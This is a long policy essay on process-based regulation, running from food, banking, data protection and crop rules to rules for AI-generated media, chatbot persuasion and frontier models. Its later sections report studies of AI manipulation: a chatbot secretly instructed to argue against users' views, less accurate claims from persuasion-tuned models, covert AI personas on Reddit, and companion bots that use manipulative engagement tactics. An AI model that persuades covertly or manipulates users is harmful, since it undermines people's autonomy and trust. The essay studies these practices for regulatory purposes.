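Food and social media feeds both belong in the bottom right cell. The FDA observed that no two juice makers use the same ingredients, techniques and buildings, so a single list of required equipment would suit few of them. The Digital Services Act already requires risk assessments for social media feeds. Coglianese recommends management-based rules for new technology generally, because firms understand their own products better than officials do.

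A firm's better knowledge is also the method's main weakness. The regulator is asking the firm to look for problems that it may then have to pay to fix. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a firm that sees a 10 percent chance that a planning exercise will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance that the exercise will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to remove:

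0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The firm now does better if it never looks for hazards. If the law requires it to look, it does better with a shallow analysis that leaves out hazards that are expensive to fix, especially ones an inspector is unlikely to notice.

### How plans turn into paperwork

Early results from meat plants are consistent with that incentive. The Department of Agriculture closely reviewed 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The reviewed plants were fewer than 1 percent of the total, and some may have lacked the expertise to do the analysis well, so the figures do not prove that managers were hiding anything.

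Inspectors were present in every meat plant and could check whether staff followed a plan, but most lacked the training to tell whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

The FDA had much less contact with the seafood processors it regulated. It visited each one about once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half the cases the line was not running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.

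Coglianese warns that management-based rules, too, risk becoming "empty paperwork exercises" over time, and thinks regulators need auditors who can tell serious planning from box-ticking. He cites a comparison of American states which found that plants reduced toxic pollution more in states with laws that made firms plan how to prevent it, at least for the first six years.

Massachusetts's 1989 law on toxic chemicals required firms to write plans for using fewer of them, but not to carry those plans out. Even so, about 80 percent of surveyed plants reported that they had done at least some of what they planned. The law worked partly because using fewer chemicals often saves money, whereas a platform could not expect to save money by making its feed less absorbing. Even for pollution, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*,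 doubt that planning rules produce large or reliable enough results to be society's main approach.

### Supervising the whole financial system

Before 2008, bank supervisors mostly examined one bank at a time. That approach can miss a danger that arises from how sound banks respond to each other. Suppose ten identical banks must each hold capital (their owners' money) worth at least 5 percent of their assets. Each then loses 1 on its loans and sells assets to get back to 5 percent.

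| Stage | Assets | Capital | Capital as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| After the loss | 99 | 4 | 4.0% |
| After selling 19 of assets | 80 | 4 | 5.0% |
| After the sales push prices down by 2% | 78.4 | 2.4 | 3.1% |

If only one bank sold 19 of assets, prices would hardly move and the bank would be safe. When all ten sell, they end up weaker than before, and each has to shrink to 48 to meet the rule again. An examiner at any of the banks would see a cautious response to a small loss. As with the doubling feed, the damage comes from a sequence of lawful steps.

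After the 2008 financial crisis, governments began supervising the financial system as a whole. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators that looks for risks across firms, and a similar EU board opened in 2011. New international standards let national authorities require extra capital of up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets when lending across the economy grows too fast, which one bank's accounts can't show. Supervisors also run stress tests that apply the same hypothetical recession to all the large banks at once. In the first major American test, in 2009, regulators examined 19 firms and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion in capital.

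Better records made some of this possible. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, officials struggled to work out who would lose money, partly because databases listed the same company under different names. Governments later backed a standard identification code for companies and required firms to report their trades in derivatives, contracts that can spread one firm's losses to others.

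Some evidence suggests that the new tools restrain lending. In *The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies* (2017), Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven compared 119 countries between 2000 and 2013 and found that credit generally grew more slowly where authorities used these tools. The effect was weaker in countries with open financial systems, and people borrowed more from abroad, which suggests that some borrowers were avoiding the rules. Countries choose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison cannot fully isolate their effect.

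Supervisors can still see a problem and do too little about it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did find.

Regulators have also found it hard to extend system-wide rules beyond banks. The American council can place an insurer or finance company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could endanger the financial system. It designated four companies, including the insurer MetLife. A federal judge overturned the MetLife designation in 2016, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. By the end of 2018, none of the four was still designated.

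### Data protection and the consent notice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, was designed to govern a process. It regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes almost anything an organisation does with data about people, from collecting it to deleting it. Much of what it requires is management-based regulation. An organisation needs a legal ground for its processing and may collect only the data its purpose requires. Most organisations must also keep a register of what they do with the data and assess risky uses in advance.

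Laws of this kind are older than the web. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in 1970, when the main worry was large government computers. No disaster had prompted the act. Germany had restricted the publication of people's photographs in 1907, so a rule on the visible output did come first, but Hesse acted early in the history of computer records. This case is harder to reconcile with the claim than meat inspection is.

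Privacy enforcement better fits the claim that policy attends to visible outputs. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and an older EU law requires websites to ask before they store most tracking files, or cookies, on a visitor's device. Websites therefore show consent notices, which an official can check in a minute by counting the clicks needed to refuse. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them.

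Consent notices do affect what people choose. In a small experiment with 40 people, reported in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Nouwens and colleagues also examined 680 notices on popular British websites for the paper and found that only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from EU law. But a fair notice controls only the choice itself and does not show the visitor how many companies receive the data afterwards or what they infer from it.

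Even a case about the data processing itself can end in another notice to users. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million for relying on its terms of service as the legal ground for personalised advertising. By the end of that year, Meta was asking European users either to consent to such advertising or to pay for a version without it, and the advertising system continued for everyone who consented.

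Responsibility is also difficult to assign when many firms handle the same data. In 2022, the Belgian regulator fined the advertising association IAB Europe €250,000 over the system that records people's consent choices and passes them to advertisers. A Brussels court upheld the fine in 2025 but ruled that the association was not responsible for what other companies later did with the data.

Regulators have sometimes used their wider powers. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to check that the software assigning work to its riders did not discriminate against them. The riders were an identifiable group and one company ran the software, so the process was easier to trace than an advertising auction.

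The law also changed some data flows that visitors could not see. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). For EU visitors, the websites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15 percent in the week after the GDPR took effect. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but an effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had watched most closely.

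### Genetically modified crops as the reverse case

Critics of crop regulation accuse governments of paying too much attention to how a crop was produced. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) describes a "process-based" system as one that requires a safety review for crops made with certain genetic techniques, but not for crops with similar traits produced in other ways. In a product-based system, regulators look at the traits of the finished plant. *An Outlook on Global Regulatory Landscape for Genome-Edited Crops* classifies the EU's system as process-based and the United States' as product-based.

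American biotechnology policy grew out of an effort to avoid new legislation. In the 1970s scientists had adopted voluntary limits on genetic research, and the field became more respectable when no accidents followed. Marden (2003), in *Risk and Regulation*, recounts that Congress held hearings on modified crops in the 1980s and that the Reagan administration, anxious to protect the country's lead in biotechnology, worked to prevent a special law. In its 1986 framework, the administration divided the subject among three existing agencies and told them to judge the product, which suited its wish to regulate lightly.

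The EU adopted its rules on modified crops before any such crop had caused a known disaster, which counts against the claim that visible outputs come first. But the rules only weakly support the idea that legislators can govern hidden processes, because a developer applies for approval of a particular plant and must disclose how it was made. Officials do not have to reconstruct the method.

Critics object that the method used to make a crop is a poor guide to its danger. Gould, Amasino and colleagues (2022), in *Toward product-based regulation of crops*, call process-based approaches "no longer fit for purpose". *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics* notes that most countries regulate herbicide-tolerant plants strictly if developers moved genes between organisms in a laboratory, but hardly at all if breeders got a similar result by inducing random mutations. It adds that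 a product-based system need not be lenient, since officials could demand extensive tests of any plant with a risky trait. The polemic *Product, not process!* compares regulators to Procrustes, who in Greek myth stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed.

Gene editing has strengthened this objection. Some edits make a small change that could also have occurred in nature, and the resulting plant can be indistinguishable from a conventionally bred one, as *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* explains. An inspector who has only the plant may be unable to tell whether the process rule applies.

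Others reply that product versus process is a false choice. Jennifer Kuzma, a specialist in biotechnology policy, argued in *Reboot the Debate on Genetic Engineering* (2016) that both matter and that the dispute was holding up better regulation. The two systems also overlap. In the EU, the method used to develop a crop determines whether it needs a review, but the review then examines the plant for toxins, allergens and environmental effects. The National Academies found that the elements of scientific risk assessment were broadly similar across countries, and attributed much of the difference in policy to culture and politics.

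In practice, the American system also depends on the method used to modify a plant. Department of Agriculture rules from the 1980s cover engineered plants that might be plant pests, often because the developer used genetic material from a pest to make them. In 2011 the department decided it could not regulate a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass under these rules, because the developer had used no such material. A similar grass made with pest DNA would have needed a review. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques* lists such inconsistency among the drawbacks of the American approach.

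Both systems are changing. In 2026 the EU approved a law on gene-edited plants that will apply from mid-2028, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026). Plants with minor changes that could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding will be exempt from the full review for modified organisms. Plants with more complex edits will still need that review, as will any plants edited to tolerate herbicides or kill insects. The review required under the new law therefore depends on the method, the size of the change and the trait.

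In 2024, after environmental groups sued, a US court struck down the Department of Agriculture's latest revision of its biotechnology rules, and the older version returned. The department has since asked the public whether it should abandon those rules. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation of biotechnology, wants both governments to treat all engineered crops like conventional ones.

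### What made process rules possible

| | Food | Finance | Data protection | EU crop rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier disaster | 1993 outbreak | 2008 crisis | None before the first laws | None involving such crops |
| Contact with officials | Daily for meat, about yearly for seafood | Regular examinations | Often only after a complaint | During the application |
| Main records | Logs from control points | Accounts and trade reports | The organisation's own register | The developer's test data |
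| Who answers for it | The plant | Each firm, for its own conduct | Often disputed when data is shared | The applicant |

A disaster can speed up a process rule, but legislators sometimes act without a disaster, as they did in Hesse and with the EU's crop rules. Records and a responsible firm were present more consistently than a disaster. Regulators made the least progress on the process where responsibility was unclear, as in advertising auctions, and there they went back to regulating the notice.

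Frequent contact helps only if officials understand what they are looking at. Meat inspectors were in the plants every day and still missed weak plans, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had issued dozens of warnings. Seafood inspectors visited only once a year, so they had little chance to see a plan in operation.

All four fields ended up with process rules, so comparing them cannot prove that these conditions caused the rules. Geddes warned about this problem of choosing cases by their outcome. A better test would add industries that had records and a responsible firm but had no process rule. Social media was one such industry for years. Platforms ran their own ranking software and stored viewing histories, but no official had a routine right to inspect them.

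## Rules for AI-generated media and the persuasive power of conversation

Chatbots meet two of the conditions that helped regulators govern food plants and banks. The company that runs a chatbot can record every conversation, and outsiders usually know which company that is. A fake video is still easier to judge, because anyone can play it. If governments attend to visible outputs first, their binding rules on synthetic images, audio and video should predate any on what a chatbot does throughout a conversation. Notices telling people that they are talking to an AI are an intermediate case, because they concern conversation but an official can check them by reading the first line.

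### Laws on fake images, voices and videos

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old from Texas, used AI to turn her photographs into fake nude images and spread them on Snapchat. Her family spent almost nine months trying to get them taken down. Berry then campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, a deadline that took effect a year later, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

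Voice cloning has caused harm too. In January 2024, automated calls using a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under an existing rule against falsified caller ID. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

States have had laws on election deepfakes since at least 2019, when Texas made it a crime to create a deceptive video to harm a candidate or influence an election and publish it within 30 days of the vote. By the end of 2025, 28 states had such laws, many of which allow fake recordings if they are labeled as fake. Some of these laws have failed in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws from the previous year. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content,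 which he found conflicted with Section 230. The other banned people from distributing such content, which he found violated the First Amendment. Rules on feeds have met the same two objections, so targeting visible content does not protect a rule from them.

The European Union's rules on synthetic media are part of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The table summarises its main duties, based on the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

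| Duty | Who has to comply | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | The system's provider | When it is obvious |
| Put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text | The system's provider | Help with standard editing |
| Label deepfakes so that people can see or hear the label | Professional users | A lighter duty for evident art and satire |
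| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Professional users | Text that a person has reviewed or an editor controls |

Companies can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake for private purposes and posts it on social media, although other laws may. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The EU's new prohibitions on non-consensual deepfakes and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material took effect the same day, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

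The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) gives fraud, impersonation and misinformation as reasons for the transparency rules. A label can help with all three, because each depends on a mistaken belief about where something came from. It helps less when a machine persuades people who already know they are talking to one. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the new provisions cannot by themselves address the broader threats to European democracies, including foreign interference and internal division.

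### How a chatbot can adapt its arguments

In interactive persuasion, a system adjusts what it says based on a person's replies. Rosenberg likened this loop to a thermostat, which measures a house's temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heat up or down. A persuasive chatbot would measure a person's reactions and compare them with the opinion or purchase that its sponsor wants.

The rent campaign described earlier could use such a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot first tells a homeowner that the proposed limit would protect elderly tenants. She replies that she worries about landlords neglecting repairs, so it stops talking about tenants and describes how the city inspects buildings. When she asks about the cost of inspections, the chatbot stays on that subject because it interests her. Each of the chatbot's statements could be true without showing why the chatbot chose it.

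Rosenberg wanted regulators to stop platforms from "closing the loop" around users to persuade them, for example by barring platforms from tracking emotions through voices and faces. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. In most other settings, a business that uses it must tell people, but the Commission says that this notice need not reveal the purpose. A person could therefore be told that software is reading her face but not that the business is using it to sell her something.

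El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm results from what a person comes to believe or do, such as developing an eating disorder after a chatbot recommends a stricter diet. Process harm results from how the chatbot persuades. It occurs when the chatbot exploits a person's biases or misrepresents facts, which weakens her ability to decide for herself. By this definition, sound arguments based on relevant facts do no process harm, even if they lead to a bad outcome.

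El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, observed that AI companies' policies mainly addressed outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. Those policies work for clear cases but less well for advice such as counting calories, which may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The researchers therefore listed six mechanisms that companies could look for in the process. The last column of the table adds what an inspector would need to recognise each example.

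| Mechanism | Example | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery | Several conversations, since one compliment is harmless |
| Anthropomorphism | Claiming to have feelings | One reply |
| Personalisation | Fitting arguments to the user's views | Replies to other users, for comparison |
| Deception | Inventing expertise | One reply and a fact check |
| Manipulative strategies | Threats or fearmongering | Often one reply |
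| Altered choices | Cherry-picking | Knowledge of what the chatbot left out |

### Conversation against a written message

The largest published comparison of conversation with fixed text supports part of Rosenberg's warning. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Others read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions 2.94 points (41 percent) further than reading its message, which implies effects of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. The advantage was 52 percent for GPT-4.5, a later model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect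 of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

The conversations in this comparison gave people a chance to reply, but they also lasted nine minutes on average and could contain far more material than 200 words. The amount of material seems to matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values, and found that models persuaded people most when told to supply facts and evidence. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

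Personalising the conversation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also covered age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than 1. Another technique came closer to Rosenberg's loop. At each turn, a second model used the conversation so far to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most, and sent that one. This added 2.32 points for open-source models and about 0.63 for commercial ones. Adjusting replies during the conversation therefore does help, though less than the thermostat comparison might suggest.

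In the same experiments, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But telling a different model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, a conversation full of factual claims is rational persuasion when the claims are accurate and moves towards manipulation as they become less accurate. A law against all persuasive chatbots would cover both rational persuasion and manipulation.

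### A correction on personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) at first seemed to show a much larger benefit from personal data. They assigned 900 people to short online debates on questions such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 percent compared with a human opponent who had none. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4 percent (1.812 ÷ 2.812) of the cases in which the two differed.

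Measuring the effect of the personal data, however, requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* for a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7 percent increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from a 2.9 percent decrease to a 127.6 percent increase. That range is too wide to show that personal data helped or to rule out a large benefit. The much larger British experiments are the better guide, and the small effect they found agrees with earlier research on political microtargeting.

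The debates also give reason to doubt that AI notices protect people against persuasion. Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three quarters of the time, and those who thought they were facing an AI tended to agree with it more. Salvi and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. People may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or may have guessed that such well-made arguments came from one.

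### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Newer models have out-persuaded people who persuade competitively or professionally. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

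The AI lost its advantage and did no better than coached debaters once the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restrictions, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. The result is strong because the researchers changed the AI's pace and length directly. It also suggests a process rule that nobody has yet adopted, which would limit how fast and how much a chatbot may write when trying to persuade.

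The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues add that, in existing research, labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. The EU's notice may still prevent fraud and impersonation, but this evidence gives little reason to expect it to protect people from being persuaded.

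Persuasion affected donations as well as opinions. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that reached voters in the last week before an election would therefore lose less of its effect than one that began in spring.

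### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these participants had agreed to discuss a set topic for pay. In ordinary use, people ask chatbots for recipes and help with spreadsheets, so a company that wanted to influence their views on a subject would have to wait for it to come up or have the chatbot raise it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this difference matters. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

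For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only where that seemed natural, such as in a conversation about jobs. The rest had an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group, chosen at random, had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

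| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about the policy in a persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

The hidden persuasion had a barely detectable effect, and the 1-point change in support could easily be chance. One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the hidden instructions had seen any mention of basic income. The share rose to 60 percent after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. But rarity explains only part of the result, because even among people whom the persuasion reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open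 conversation.

The tenfold difference probably exaggerates how weak hidden persuasion is. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden mention, when some of the effect would have worn off. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within a day of the survey, the hidden effect was 0.099, although Velez and colleagues warn against reading this comparison as causal. They had also told the chatbot to be restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it.

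The researchers also made persuasion easier than usual by choosing a policy on which few Americans have firm views and by paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, participants whose chatbot had hidden instructions rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

The number of people an AI talks to matters as much as how persuasive it is. If 2 percent of voters had a conversation that shifted support by 21 points, overall support would change by 0.42 points. That is enough to decide a very close vote, but far less than the laboratory figure suggests. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly called people's unwillingness to sustain long political discussions with an AI a "critical bottleneck".

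Velez and colleagues argue that auditors could catch hidden persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. In their experiment, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one mention. But she would find arguments both for and against the policy, and might conclude that the chatbot was balanced. To discover that it was contradicting each user, she would need to know what each user had believed beforehand. A company with one political goal would be easier to catch, because its chatbot's arguments would all favor the same side.

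### Networks of AI personas

People can also use AI to persuade others in places where they already argue. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted about 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used software to guess some users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. They reported in a draft that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, but the comparison was not randomised. They dropped plans to publish after users and Reddit objected.

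In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn that many such personas could work together. Each could keep a consistent character for months, join a different community and tell the others what had worked. A reader might then see the same opinion from an apparent nurse, farmer and student, and mistake one operator's message for public opinion. The rarity of political openings in Velez and colleagues' experiment does not count against this forecast, because people on a political forum have already raised the subject.

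Each post may be a lawful opinion, as with the reworded messages that Daepp and colleagues found in India. The EU's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, so it excludes a persona that only writes. The duty to label text on matters of public interest could apply to a professional operator, but not if a qualified person reviewed the substance of every post. Even if every post were labelled, readers would not learn from the labels that all the posts had the same author.

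The Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing the network of accounts behind the posts. Since August 2023, it has required the largest platforms to consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services adds to systemic risks. This duty took effect three years before the EU's requirement to label deepfakes. Platforms can compare the timing and connections of accounts, while outsiders see only the posts.

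### Europe's ban on manipulation

The clearest evidence against the prediction is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, 18 months before the labelling duties. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it as covering "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It therefore combines El-Sayed and colleagues' two kinds of harm, since it requires both a manipulative process and an actual or likely harmful outcome.

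Legislators broadened the ban during negotiations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission had proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and that later amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. The ban also came to cover systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, likewise read the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes the ban as limited to intentional manipulation, which seems to conflict with the ban's wording, "objective, or the effect".

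That article is more convincing about the requirement of significant harm. It argues that misleading chatbot answers very likely fall outside the ban, because the guidelines focus on serious harm to a person's health or finances. A voter who changes her mind about basic income suffers neither kind of harm. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) similarly calls it problematic but "still legal" for models to bias how users express and interpret opinions.

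The guidelines' examples also suggest a narrow ban. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the ban may not cover incidental manipulation. As an example of deception, it mentions a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, companion systems designed to increase engagement are unlikely to cause significant harm if they use no manipulative or deceptive practices. It is difficult to say when encouragement to keep talking becomes manipulative, and a regulator could hardly judge that from one reply.

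### Companion chatbots and the deaths of young users

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it, much as the Los Angeles court later separated the design of feeds from their content. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a chatbot's design can be separated from its words.

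The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content but that nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. On the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Testers would not find that weakness by sending a chatbot one worrying message and checking the reply.

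New York and California responded with laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start and at least every three hours of continuing use. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires operators to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, and to take measures against showing them sexually explicit images.

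Most of these requirements concern notices and forbidden outputs. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night would spend 180 hours with it in three months and never reach the three-hour reminder. The suicide procedures go further by requiring the operator to respond to what a user reveals. But an operator could comply by scanning for single alarming messages and miss a user who grows more isolated over several weeks without sending one.

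California legislators considered governing the interaction more directly. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but they removed that provision. They also passed a second bill, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbot could foreseeably prioritize agreeing with a child over accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, fearing that it could amount to a complete ban for minors. Character.AI set its own age limit, ending open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025.

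Other states have adopted rules on the interaction itself. Since May 2025, Utah has barred mental health chatbots from using what people tell them to select or tailor advertisements. This interrupts Rosenberg's loop between sensing and adjusting, but only for one kind of product and one purpose. Washington State's 2026 law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques with minors. These techniques include excessive praise meant to create attachment and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave.

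### Which rules came first

| In effect from | Synthetic media | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Virginia bans sharing fake nude images to harass people | California bans bots that hide what they are to make a sale or influence a vote |
| September 2019 | Texas bans deceptive election videos | – |
| February 2025 | – | EU bans harmful manipulation |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act makes publishing fake intimate images a crime | Utah limits mental health chatbots |
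| November 2025 | – | New York requires notices and suicide procedures |
| January 2026 | – | California adds protections for minors |
| August 2026 | EU requires marks and labels | EU requires AI notices |
| December 2026 | EU bans AI for non-consensual deepfakes | – |
| January 2027 | – | Washington restricts manipulative engagement |

The prediction fails even in the United States if required notices count as rules about conversation, because California's bot law took effect on the same day as Virginia's law on fake images. If only rules on the interaction itself count, American states regulated media almost six years earlier. Much of that gap reflects the technology, since few people had fluent conversations with a machine before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Utah regulated the interaction two and a half years after that release.

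The EU banned manipulation before it required labels, which is the reverse of the predicted order. The gap is smaller in practice than the dates suggest, because enforcement of both the ban and the transparency rules formally starts in August 2026, according to Reed Smith. The labelling rules will also be easier to enforce, because proving a breach of the manipulation ban requires showing significant harm.

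## Rules for AI models and the risks of development, use and interaction

Chatbot users can save a conversation and show it to a regulator, but nobody outside an AI company can do the same with a system that only its staff use. If policy attends to visible outputs first, laws on the most capable AI are likely to focus on the trained model, which is a file, and its release, which has a date. Legislators are likely to be slower to address internal deployment (a developer's use of AI inside its own organisation), AI agents that act together, and social changes that build up over years.

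### Counting the operations

Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and some laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. This number, called a compute threshold, serves as a rough test of ability. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes how a model's training loss, a measure of its errors, falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. A common estimate of the arithmetic is:

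operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. For an invented model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

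6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The hypothetical model's training therefore took about seven times the European threshold and 28 percent less than the Californian one.

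| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
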